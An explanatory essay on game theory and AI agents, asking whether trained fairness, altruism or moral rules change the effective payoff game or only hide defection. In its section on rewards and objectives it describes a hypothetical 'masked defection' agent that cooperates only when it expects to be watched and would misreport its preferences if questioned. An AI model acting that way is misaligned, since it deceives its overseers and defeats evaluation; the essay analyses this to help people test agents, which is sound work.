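# Do social preferences trained into AI agents change the game they play, or only hide defection?

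## What it means to change a game

In economics, a person has social preferences when their ranking of outcomes depends on what happens to other people as well as on their own gain. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* defines the term similarly and offers altruism, one such preference, as a possible reason why people often cooperate where self-interest favours defection. Researchers now try to train something similar into AI agents, including large language models and small reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They reward agents for acting fairly, helping the other side or keeping to a moral rule, and hope these agents will cooperate where agents trained only on their own score would not.

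Whether that hope is sound depends on how training changes the agent. Training might change the agent's goals so that cooperating becomes its best choice, or it might leave those goals unchanged and only teach the agent when defection gets punished. Game theory has precise terms for this difference, and most of them can be shown in a table with four cells.

### The dilemma and its neighbours

The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* includes a version of the game without any prisoners. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Both like two caps better than one, and any cap better than none. Each must choose between keeping the cap and giving it to the other. Suppose a swap is worth 3 points to each, staying as they are 1 point, walking off with both caps 4, and going bareheaded 0. Bill's points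 come first in each cell:

| | Rose gives (cooperates) | Rose keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill keeps (defects)** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are usually written T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. A game of this shape is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

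A best reply is the action that earns a player the most points against a particular action by the other. If Rose gives, Bill gets 4 by keeping and 3 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is his best reply either way, so it strictly dominates giving, and the same holds for Rose. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best reply to the other. The only one in this table is for both to keep, which earns them 1 point each. Both would prefer the swap, but if both give, either can gain a point by keeping instead. A promise beforehand makes no difference unless breaking it carries a penalty, because the payoffs stay the same.

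Two comparisons decide all this. R against T settles how to answer a cooperator, and P against S settles how to answer a defector. Changing one or both of them gives a different game:

| Game | T, R, P, S | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | defect | defect | both defect |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | cooperate | defect | both cooperate, or both defect |
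| Snowdrift | 4, 3, 1, 2 | defect | cooperate | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Cooperation dominates | 2, 3, 1, 2 | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate |

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test learning agents on the first three games and distinguish the games by the order of their four payoffs. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together. It is a coordination game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, so turning a dilemma into a stag hunt makes cooperation possible for self-consistent players but doesn't guarantee it. The last row is the only one in which a player does best to cooperate no matter what the other does.

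### Material and effective payoffs

Bill's 4 could become a 2 even though he gets two caps either way. Perhaps he minds that Rose has none, and this lowers the outcome's value to him by 2 points. The caps are his material payoff, which is what the game gives a player before any concern for others is counted. The 2 is his effective payoff, which is the value of the outcome under Bill's own objective once that concern is included.

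In 1967 the economist Amartya Sen compared two games in a discussion of discount rates and how much an economy should save. The first, which he called the isolation paradox, is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. In the second, the assurance game, each person wants to contribute provided the others do too; with two players, this is the stag hunt. People in the isolation paradox need a way to bind everyone to contribute, while people in the assurance game need only confidence that the others will.

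Social psychologists reached the same idea by a different route. The chapter *Interdependence theory* dates the theory of that name to a 1959 book by John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, with a fuller statement in 1978. The later book distinguishes a "given" matrix from an "effective" one, a distinction that Borden (1983) examines at length in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*. The given matrix reflects the environment, the institutions around the players, and their own needs and skills. The effective matrix is the one they act on after each has taken the other into account. In Borden's example, two partners in separate rooms each push a black or a red button. If both push black, they win $1 each, and if both push red, they lose $1 each. If only one pushes red, that partner wins $2 and the other loses $2. If both partners care only about their joint winnings, the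 four outcomes are worth 2, 0, 0 and −2 to each of them, and black is the better button whatever the other does. The given matrix is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, while the effective matrix belongs in the last row of the table above.

"Given" payoffs are not quite the same as "material" payoffs, because they already depend on a person's needs and skills. Borden also doubted that couples consult a selfish matrix first and then revise it. Years with a partner may have changed how much someone likes going to the cinema or dislikes cleaning the flat, so that they no longer have a purely selfish ranking to start from. In the button game the two matrices are easy to separate because an experimenter sets the first one. AI agents, at least in research, are closer to the button game than to the couples, because somebody wrote down the environment's payoffs.

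Changing an agent's motive does not always change the game it plays, and a motive that does change the game need not be social. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* describes artificial agents that each have a favourite level of incentive, I\*. An agent perceives the value of each payoff as T minus the distance between that payoff and I\*. The paper proves that for "power-motivated" agents, whose I\* lies between T and the midpoint of T and R, the perceived game is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the midpoint is 3.5. An agent with I\* at 3.8 perceives these payoffs as 3.8, 3.2, 1.2 and 0.2, which keeps their order. An agent with I\* at 3.2 perceives them as 3.2, 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8, which is a stag hunt, so it would answer cooperation with cooperation even though it cares nothing for anyone else.

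### The objection that there was no dilemma

A strict game theorist will object that the payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything that motivates the players. If Bill minds leaving Rose bareheaded, then his payoff of 4 was wrong from the start, and he was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

The best-known defender of this view is the game theorist Ken Binmore, whose argument Lehtinen (2011) reconstructs in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. The modeler first asks what a player would do on learning that the other had cooperated. If the player would defect, the modeler assigns defection a higher payoff than cooperation in that case. The modeler then repeats the question for the case where the other had defected. Payoffs assigned this way record the player's choices and do not cause them. On this view, a player with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma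 defects by construction, so a player who cooperates must be playing a different game, and "a prisoner's dilemma with fairness" is a contradiction in terms.

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, makes a related complaint about laboratory experiments. The experimenter controls the available moves and their material consequences, which Weibull calls a game protocol. A game also includes the players' preferences, which experimenters mostly assume. In his example, a proposer offers a 50/50 or a 90/10 split of some money, and a responder may reject the 90/10 split and leave both with nothing. If people care only about their own money, the proposer offers 90/10 and the responder accepts. In experiments, proposers often offered much more than the minimum and responders often rejected small shares, which researchers first took as evidence against the equilibrium concept. Weibull answers that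 the data refuted a combination of assumptions, including the assumption that the responder prefers a small share to nothing. The protocol in his example allows three courses of play, which each player can rank in six strict orders, so it could be any of 36 games.

Lehtinen accepts much of this. Players who really are in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should defect, and if one of them cooperates, the payoff table must be missing some of that player's motives or constraints. But he rejects the claim that choices made in a game can define the payoffs of that same game. When Bill and Rose both keep their caps, an observer sees only one of the four possible outcomes and learns nothing about how Bill ranks two caps against a swap. Players never choose freely among all the outcomes, and asking what Bill would do if he already knew Rose's move is asking about a different situation. So payoffs have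 to represent preferences, and someone has to learn those preferences from something other than the choices made in the game.

Lehtinen's side of the argument matters for AI agents because, if choices in the game defined the payoffs, an agent that cooperated would by definition have cooperative payoffs. It would then make no sense to suspect that the agent would rather defect.

The rest of the objection is not a problem once the two games have separate names. The environment fixes the material game, which is Weibull's protocol, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 regardless of who plays. The agents' objectives fix the effective game. Training an agent doesn't alter the material game, so "changing the game" can only mean changing the effective one. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only if both agents' objectives change. If Bill's payoff of 4 falls to 2 while Rose's stays at 4, keeping still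 dominates for Rose and Bill's best reply is to keep, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

The effective game can be hard to identify from a payoff table. Weibull cites an experiment in which responders' willingness to reject a split depended on what else the proposer could have offered, so the value they placed on an outcome did not depend only on the final sums of money. He also imagines two people who are each generous if and only if the other is, and a coin toss that decides who divides the money. This protocol supports at least two consistent games, one in which both want an equal split and one in which both want 90 for themselves. Agents whose goodwill depends on the other's goodwill may well also have more than one possible effective game.

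### From a reward to an objective

The reward used to train an agent is not necessarily the agent's objective. Ren and colleagues' method is a convenient example because they write out both the environment's payoff and a modified training reward. Each agent plays against four neighbours, who then rate its conduct. The agent's reputation is a running average of these ratings, between 0 and 1. Its training reward is β times the environment's payoff, plus (1 − β) times the agent's reputation times that same payoff. When β is 1, the agent learns from its own payoff alone.

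For simplicity, this example gives cooperators in the running matrix a fixed reputation of 1 and defectors a fixed reputation of 0. In the actual method, the agents learn how to rate each other, so reputations change. With β at one half, T falls from 4 to 2 and P falls from 1 to 0.5, while R stays at 3 and S stays at 0. These rewards form a stag hunt, as they do for any β above 0 and below three quarters.

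That is a fact about the rewards, though, which are separate from the agent. Ren and colleagues train their agents with a policy-gradient method. After a stretch of play, the algorithm adjusts the agent's network to make each action it took more or less likely, weighting each adjustment by the total reward that followed. Once training stops, nobody needs to compute the reward any longer, and only the network remains, turning observations into actions. No step copies the reward formula into the network. The network may have come to rank outcomes as the formula does, but an agent that has only met one matrix and cooperative neighbours can also collect the full reward in other ways.

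At least three hypotheses fit such an agent. The first is a changed objective, meaning that the agent now values outcomes differently whether or not it is watched. If its effective game is a stag hunt, it is a conditional cooperator, cooperating if and only if it expects the other player to. The second is fixed habit, meaning that training taught the cooperative action itself, and the agent repeats it even where its supposed values call for another. The third is masked defection, meaning that the agent still prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3 and cooperates only where the detection probability q is high enough that it expects to do worse by defecting. This q is the agent's own estimate of the chance that a defection is noticed and has consequences.

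In the table, each kind of agent takes Bill's place and expects Rose to give. In the last column, handing over a cap now destroys it, so giving helps nobody.

| | Watched | Unwatched | Unwatched, and giving destroys the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed objective | gives | gives | keeps |
| Fixed habit | gives | gives | gives |
| Masked defection | gives | keeps | keeps |

Ordinary training shows only the first column, where the three agents are alike. A real agent might also be a mixture, acting from habit in familiar settings and calculating more in unfamiliar ones.

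The question of whether social preferences change the game or only hide defection omits the middle row, where an agent cooperates out of routine. Such an agent has acquired no new ranking of outcomes and is hiding nothing. Someone who overlooks this case may credit the agent with concern for others when it cooperates unwatched, or accuse it of having schemed all along when the routine breaks down in an unfamiliar game.

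Asking an agent what it prefers may not reveal whether training changed its objective. Weibull proposes a similar method for people, in which subjects rank every possible course of play, but warns that they may have reason to misreport their rankings if they expect to play afterwards against opponents who have been told them. An agent that only hides its defection would have the same reason, and its best answer would be the ranking that an agent with a changed objective would give.

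## How fairness, altruism and moral rules rewrite the payoffs

Suppose training has worked perfectly, and Bill and Rose now value outcomes by the formula their designer wrote down. The game they play then depends on that formula. Economists have given separate, precise formulas to fairness, altruism and morality, which sound much alike in conversation, and these formulas can turn the same material game into quite different effective games.

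We find the effective game by replacing each material payoff with its effective value and then comparing R with T and P with S as before. Both players have the same preference below, except where one is selfish.

Some of the differences don't show up in the running matrix, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 point whatever the other does. Two variants reveal them. In the first, having both caps is worth 5 instead of 4. In the second, Bill and Rose are fonder of the caps they already own, so each keeping their own is worth 2 instead of 1.

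| Matrix | T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R) | Gain from defecting against a defector (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher temptation | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Better fallback | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three are prisoner's dilemmas.

### Aversion to inequality

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people act fairly in some experiments and take whatever they can get in others. In their model, some people dislike unequal outcomes and will give up money to make them more equal. With two players, such a person's effective payoff is:

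own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the other is behind)

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time, so α measures how much a person minds being behind and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that it is no larger than α because people seem to mind being behind more. Someone with a β of one half is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a person who has less. Someone with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible.

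When both players cooperate or both defect, they earn the same, so R stays at 3 and P stays at 1. A lone defector is 4 points ahead and a lone cooperator is 4 points behind. Bill's effective payoffs are therefore:

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3 | −4α |
| **Bill keeps** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill does at least as well by giving when 3 ≥ 4 − 4β, or β ≥ 1/4. In any prisoner's dilemma, he is indifferent when β equals (T − R)/(T − S), which is the points he gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff gap that his cooperation closes. This threshold is 2/5 in the matrix with higher temptation and 1/4 in the one with the better fallback.

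If Rose keeps, Bill's best reply is also to keep, however large α and β are. Giving would lose him a point and turn an equal outcome into one that leaves him 4 points behind, so a person who dislikes inequality has even more reason to keep than a selfish person does. The effective game is therefore a stag hunt whenever β is above the threshold, and cooperation never dominates. In the earlier example, β was 1/2, so Bill's payoff of 4 fell to 2 because he minded Rose having no cap.

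A β of 1/4 is a fairly weak preference. Someone with that β would not give a dollar to a poorer person, because the transfer closes the gap between them by only 2 dollars for each dollar given. Cooperating in the running game closes the gap by 4 points for each point given up. An agent with the same objective in both settings could therefore cooperate in this game and still refuse to share in a simple test of generosity.

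Fehr and Schmidt give a condition for cooperation in public-goods games, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Suppose Bill and Rose each have 4 points, which they can keep or pay in, and the pot pays each of them 3/4 of a point for every point in it. They get 6 each if both pay in and 4 each if neither does. If only one pays in, that player gets 3 and the other gets 7. Subtracting 3 from every payoff gives the payoff matrix of the running example. Fehr and Schmidt show that cooperation is an equilibrium if, for both players, β plus the pot's rate of return (here 3/4) exceeds 1, which again means a β above 1/4.

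As before, changing only one player's preference isn't enough when both move at once. But if Rose is selfish and moves first, and Bill can see her move, she knows he will match it. She gets 3 points if she gives and 1 if she doesn't, so she gives. Bill's preference has changed her best action, even though she is still selfish.

In larger groups, a high β alone may not sustain cooperation. With four players and a pot that returns half a point to each player for every point paid in, Fehr and Schmidt's condition implies that a single selfish member leaves zero contributions as the only equilibrium, however much the other three dislike inequality. α also matters, because contributors fall behind the free rider. Suppose the return is 3/4, one of the four is selfish, and the others have a β of 0.9. The model's condition for the three to keep contributing holds if their α is also 0.9 but fails if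 it is 1.2. Training agents to resent being exploited may therefore make cooperation harder to sustain in a group with selfish members.

### Altruism

An altruist values the other player's gains no matter who is ahead. The altruist's effective payoff is their own payoff plus w times the other's, where w is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for someone who cares only about the sum of both payoffs. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses this sum as a "utilitarian" reward for a language model that plays the running matrix, which is equivalent to altruism with w = 1.

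An altruist is willing to give up at most w of his own points for each point the other player gains. If Rose cooperates, Bill loses T − R by cooperating and Rose gains R − S, so he should cooperate when w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). If Rose defects, he loses P − S by cooperating and she gains T − P, so he should cooperate when w is at least (P − S)/(T − P).

When Bill cooperates in the running game, he loses 1 point and Rose gains 3, whatever she does. Both thresholds for w are therefore 1/3. Bill always defects when w is below 1/3 and always cooperates when it is above 1/3, even if Rose defects, so no value of w makes this matrix a stag hunt.

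The thresholds come apart in the other two matrices. With w = 1/2, the effective payoffs are:

| Material T, R, P, S | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Effective T, R, P, S when w = 1/2 | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4, 4.5, 1.5, 2 | cooperation dominates |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5 | snowdrift |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 4, 4.5, 3, 2 | stag hunt |

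With the higher temptation, the game becomes snowdrift, which economists also call chicken. An altruist in this game cooperates with a defector, because giving up 1 point gains Rose 4, but defects against a cooperator, because giving up 2 points would gain her only 3. With the better fallback, an altruist who helps a defector gives up 2 points and gains her only 2, while one who helps a cooperator still gives up 1 and gains her 3. A moderate altruist therefore cooperates only with cooperators.

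Which of these happens depends on how T − R compares with P − S. If T − R is smaller, a player gives up less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, and the other player gains more. Some values of w then produce a stag hunt. If T − R is larger, some values of w produce snowdrift instead. If the two are equal, as they are in the running game, altruism turns the prisoner's dilemma directly into a game in which cooperation dominates.

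The matrix with the better fallback is a counterexample to a common generalisation about altruism. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. An altruist who would give up 2 points there to help a cooperator by 4 would also give up 1 point to help a defector by 5. An altruist who cooperates with cooperators must therefore cooperate with defectors too, so Rabin concludes that pure altruism can't make both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria. This holds for his payoffs, where T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, but not for every prisoner's dilemma.

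In their 2002 survey *Why Social Preferences Matter*, Fehr and Fischbacher also hold that altruism cannot explain conditional cooperation, because an altruist's kindness doesn't depend on how others behave. They describe two people with £10 each. Each can keep the money or send it to the other, in which case the experimenter triples it. The payoffs are those of the running matrix, in units of £10. They argue that if both people are sufficiently reciprocal, meaning that each answers kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility, the game is really a coordination game. They cite Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion for a proof.

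The claim is correct for inequity aversion, and it rightly excludes altruism for this matrix. But unconditional kindness can still produce conditional cooperation if the payoff an agent gives up by helping depends on what the other player does. Whether social preferences turn the dilemma into a coordination game therefore depends on both the preferences and the payoffs. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators may be averse to inequality, or it may be an altruist that would give up too much of its own payoff by helping defectors.

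A game in which the cost and benefit of helping stay fixed can separate the two explanations. Fehr and Fischbacher report such an experiment, a four-person public-goods game in which neither the cost of a contribution to the giver nor its benefit to the others depended on what the others gave. Half of the subjects contributed more when the rest of the group contributed more, while 30% contributed nothing. An altruist with a fixed w has no reason to respond to the others' contributions here, so the behaviour of the half who did is evidence of reciprocity or inequity aversion.

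### What if everyone did this?

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) asks which preferences evolution would favour if people could not see one another's preferences. It concludes that evolution would favour a mixture of selfishness and a rule the paper traces to Kant, to do what would be best if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull call a person with such preferences *homo moralis*, and the weight on the rule, κ, the degree of morality. In their model, evolution favours a κ equal to the extent to which people meet others who share their preferences more often than they would by chance. This is 0 when people meet at random and 1/2 between siblings who each take their values from a randomly chosen parent.

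The effective payoff of an action is 1 − κ times what it earns against the other player's actual choice, plus κ times what it would earn if the other player chose the same action. R and P stay the same because both players already choose the same action in those outcomes. T becomes a mixture of T and P, since a defector also considers what it would earn if both players defected. S becomes a mixture of S and R.

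Against a cooperator, *homo moralis* gets R from cooperating and (1 − κ)T + κP from defecting, so it cooperates when κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Against a defector, it gets (1 − κ)S + κR from cooperating and P from defecting, so it cooperates when κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

| Material T, R, P, S | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Game when κ = 0.4 | Game when κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
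| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | cooperation dominates | cooperation dominates |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | snowdrift | cooperation dominates |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |

With κ = 0.4, the same moral agent plays three different games on three fairly similar payoff matrices. With κ at exactly 1/2, it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator in both variants.

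In the running game, *homo moralis* and the altruist have the same threshold and behave alike, but they differ in the variants. In the matrix with the better fallback, a weight of one half gives the altruist a stag hunt but leaves *homo moralis* with a tie. They also differ when w or κ is 1. If T were 7 and the other payoffs stayed at 3, 1 and 0, a lone defection would produce a total of 7 points and mutual cooperation only 6, so an altruist who cares only about the total would defect against a cooperator. A player with κ = 1 would cooperate whatever the other player did, because everyone cooperating is worth 3 and everyone defecting is worth 1.

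These thresholds assume that players simply pick an action, and they can change if players may randomise, as Alger and Weibull allow. Their example uses payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, which are the payoffs of the higher-temptation matrix with 2 points added to each. *Homo moralis* then considers what would happen if everyone cooperated with the same probability as it does. If all players have the same κ, their probability of cooperating rises smoothly from 0 at κ = 1/4 to 1 at κ = 2/3. At κ = 1/2, each player cooperates two thirds of the time, whereas a player limited to pure actions would be equally willing to cooperate or defect against a cooperator. Randomising helps only when T + S is larger than R + P, so the thresholds for the other two matrices still hold.

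An agent with this objective could therefore follow its preferences exactly and still defect a third of the time, whether or not it was being watched. This matters for anyone who trains agents on the formula, as Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) do with a language model in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

A designer can also write a rule into the objective directly. Suppose Bill and Rose play the running game repeatedly, and each loses 3 points of effective payoff for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. The penalty depends on what the other player did last time, so Bill's effective matrix can change from one round to the next:

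| Rose's last move | Bill's effective T, R, P, S | Bill's best action this round |
|---|---|---|
| gave | 1, 3, −2, 0 | give, whatever Rose does now |
| kept | 4, 3, 1, 0 | keep, whatever Rose does now |

After Rose gives, cooperation dominates for Bill, as it would with any penalty larger than both T − R and P − S. After she keeps, he faces the original prisoner's dilemma, and neither matrix is a stag hunt.

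If both players look only one round ahead, each copies the other's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. If both gave or both kept in the last round, they continue to do so. If only one gave, they swap roles every round. The repeated game therefore has a self-sustaining cooperative pattern and a self-sustaining defecting pattern, much like the two equilibria of a stag hunt, even though no single round is a stag hunt.

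A player who looks further ahead may want to escape mutual defection. If Rose copies Bill's last move, he can give from now on, earning 0 this round and 3 in every later one, or keep forever and earn 1 each round. Giving is better if he values each round at more than a third of the one before. This incentive comes from the material payoffs and Rose's behaviour, so Bill would have it even without any penalty of his own.

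Tennant and colleagues use a similar penalty as their "deontological" reward, named after the branch of ethics that judges actions by whether they follow rules. Their reward replaces the game's points instead of adding to them. An agent that defects after its opponent cooperated receives the penalty, and any other legal move earns 0. Cooperating is therefore the better reply after the opponent cooperates, but after the opponent defects, both actions earn 0.

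An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat would therefore both earn 0, the highest reward available. Two agents that defect against each other in every round would also earn 0 once neither has recently cooperated. The reward penalizes betrayal but gives an agent no reason to start cooperating or to defend itself against a defector. A trained agent's response to defection must come from something else, such as its earlier training or habits it formed during this training.

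### Fairness that depends on intentions

The preferences so far assign values to outcomes, or to outcomes together with the previous move. In Rabin's model, the other player's reasons for acting also matter. Its players want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, and they judge kindness by what the other player could have done instead.

Suppose Bill expects Rose to give. She gets 3 points if he gives too and 0 if he keeps. Rabin treats the midpoint, 1.5, as the fair amount. He measures Bill's kindness as Rose's points minus the fair amount, divided by the difference between the most and the least Bill could leave her with. Giving therefore has a kindness of +1/2 and keeping has a kindness of −1/2. Bill's effective payoff is his points plus the kindness he believes Rose is showing him multiplied by (1 + his own kindness to her).

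If Rose gives, her kindness is +1/2. Bill's effective payoff is 3 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 3.75 if he gives and 4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 4.25 if he keeps. He still prefers to keep, because returning Rose's kindness is worth half a point to him but means giving up a whole point. The game therefore remains a prisoner's dilemma at payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If all the payoffs were a quarter as large, he would give up only a quarter of a point, and mutual cooperation would become what Rabin calls a fairness equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any scale, since each player sees the other as unkind and has no wish to help.

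At the smaller stakes, a table of these effective payoffs would be a stag hunt, but it would hold only for this exact situation. Rabin considers a version of the dilemma in which one player must cooperate. If Rose has to give, her giving shows Bill no kindness, so he keeps both caps however small the stakes are. He chooses between the same two outcomes as before but ranks them differently because she had no alternative. Weibull's responders similarly judged a split partly by what else the proposer could have offered. An altruist, or an agent with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, would not distinguish between a free cooperator and a forced one.

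In other games, no payoff table works even for one exact situation. Rabin's example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, though he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. Suppose he expects her to go to the boxing. If he believes that she expects him there too, her choice is reasonable and he wants to join her. If he believes that she expects him to go to the opera, then she is ruining her own evening to ruin his, and if the stakes are small enough he will go to the opera out of spite. Her action and the outcomes he can choose from are the same in both cases, but his preference reverses. No single set of payoffs for the outcomes can represent both preferences, so Rabin makes the payoffs also depend on players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) extends the approach to games in which players move in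 turn.

Rabin's formula also makes fairness matter less as the stakes rise. He supports this with a split of money that the other person can reject, as in Weibull's example. His intuition is that most people would reject 10 cents out of a dollar but accept $1 million out of $10 million, though nobody has tested sums that large. Fehr and Fischbacher report that offers and rejections changed little within the range researchers have tested, even when the money at stake was worth two or three months' wages.

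The effect of stakes depends on the formula. The thresholds for β, w and κ are ratios, so multiplying every payoff by ten leaves them unchanged. A fixed penalty of 3, however, outweighs a temptation of 1 point but not one of 10. An agent with such a penalty would cooperate in small games and defect in large ones, even though it hid nothing in the small ones.

### The resulting games

The table gives the threshold for each preference and the game each matrix becomes when both players have that preference. It assumes that players do not randomise. A player exactly at a threshold is indifferent.

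| Preference | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, β = 1/2 | β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) | never | stag hunt | stag hunt | stag hunt |
| Altruism, w = 1/2 | w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) | w ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) | cooperation dominates | snowdrift | stag hunt |
| *Homo moralis*, κ = 0.6 | κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) | cooperation dominates | cooperation dominates | stag hunt |
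| Penalty of 3 added to the payoffs, after both cooperated | penalty ≥ T − R | penalty ≥ P − S | cooperation dominates | cooperation dominates | cooperation dominates |
| Penalty of 3 added to the payoffs, after both defected | never | never | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| Rabin's fairness, when both can choose freely | T − R ≤ 1/2 | never | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |

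## Why a cooperative equilibrium may still not be reached

Suppose Bill and Rose both dislike inequality, with α and β both equal to one half. Their effective payoffs in the running game are 3 for a swap, 1 for each keeping their own cap, 2 for taking both caps and −2 for going bareheaded. This is a stag hunt, so Bill wants to match Rose's choice, but they move at the same time, so he has to guess what she will do.

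### How much trust cooperation needs

Let p be the probability Bill assigns to Rose giving. He expects 3p − 2(1 − p) points from giving and 2p + (1 − p) from keeping, so giving is at least as good when p is 0.75 or more. If he is 70% sure that Rose will give, he expects 1.5 from giving and 1.7 from keeping, so he keeps, even though he would rather swap than take both caps.

For other values of α and β, Bill should give when

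3p − 4α(1 − p) ≥ (4 − 4β)p + (1 − p), or p ≥ (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β).

The threshold is 1 when β is 1/4, so a player who only just prefers the swap has to be certain that the other will cooperate. Resentment at falling behind, measured by α, also raises the threshold. When β is 1/2, Bill needs to be 50% sure that Rose will cooperate if α is 0, 75% sure if α is 1/2 and 83% sure if α is 1.

Game theorists call the safer of the two equilibria risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Cooperation is risk-dominant when the threshold is below one half, and defection when it is above. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent test. For each equilibrium, it multiplies together what each player would lose by being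 the only one to leave, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Bill and Rose would each lose 1 point by leaving mutual cooperation and 3 by leaving mutual defection. The products are 1 and 9, so defection is risk-dominant.

The same holds for any prisoner's dilemma that Fehr and Schmidt's preferences turn into a stag hunt. A player who leaves mutual cooperation loses β(T − S) − (T − R), and one who leaves mutual defection loses α(T − S) + (P − S). Cooperation is risk-dominant only if the first loss is larger, which requires

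(β − α)(T − S) > (T − R) + (P − S).

The right-hand side is positive in every prisoner's dilemma. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, which makes the left-hand side zero or negative, so the condition never holds. They also cap β at 1, which keeps the threshold above 62.5% in the running example.

Those assumptions describe people, and designers of artificial agents needn't follow them. An agent with α = 0 and β = 0.8 cooperates in the running game once it is about 31% sure that its partner will cooperate. Altruism can also make cooperation the safer choice. In the matrix with the better fallback (4, 3, 2, 0), an altruist with w = 1/2 needs to be 67% sure that the other player will cooperate, but one with w = 0.8 needs to be only 22% sure. The first agent and the more altruistic one have low thresholds because they mind exploitation less, which is a drawback if their partners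 are selfish.

Initial distrust can also keep players from cooperating. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes players who choose the best reply to their current belief about the other player, then adjust that belief after seeing what the other does. If Bill and Rose both start out 80% sure that the other will give, they both give, and their trust grows. If they both start at 70%, they both keep, and each takes the other's move as evidence that they were right to distrust. If one starts above the threshold for giving and the other below it, the outcome depends on how each of them learns. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction.

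An agent may defect even after training has changed its preferences, so a test that treats defection as a sign of selfishness can wrongly classify the agent as selfish.

### When only one player has changed

If Rose is selfish and Bill is inequity-averse, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. If Bill is instead altruistic with w = 1/2, he gives even though Rose keeps, and ends up with 0 points to her 4. Giving is the better choice by his own objective, since the outcome is worth 2 to him and keeping would have been worth 1.5, but his cooperation gives Rose no reason to stop defecting.

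Bill may not know whether a stranger is selfish or shares his inequity aversion. Suppose a fraction x of the population shares it, with α and β both at one half, and everyone else is selfish. Selfish players never give, so Bill can't reasonably put the probability that a stranger will give above x. If preferences are hidden, cooperation can't start unless x is at least 0.75. If they are visible, inequity-averse players can cooperate with each other and keep when they meet anyone else, however rare they are.

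The table shows the average material payoffs when the inequity-averse players cooperate wherever their preferences allow it:

| | Hidden preferences, x at least 0.75 | Visible preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse player | 3x | 1 + 2x |
| Selfish player | 1 + 3x | 1 |

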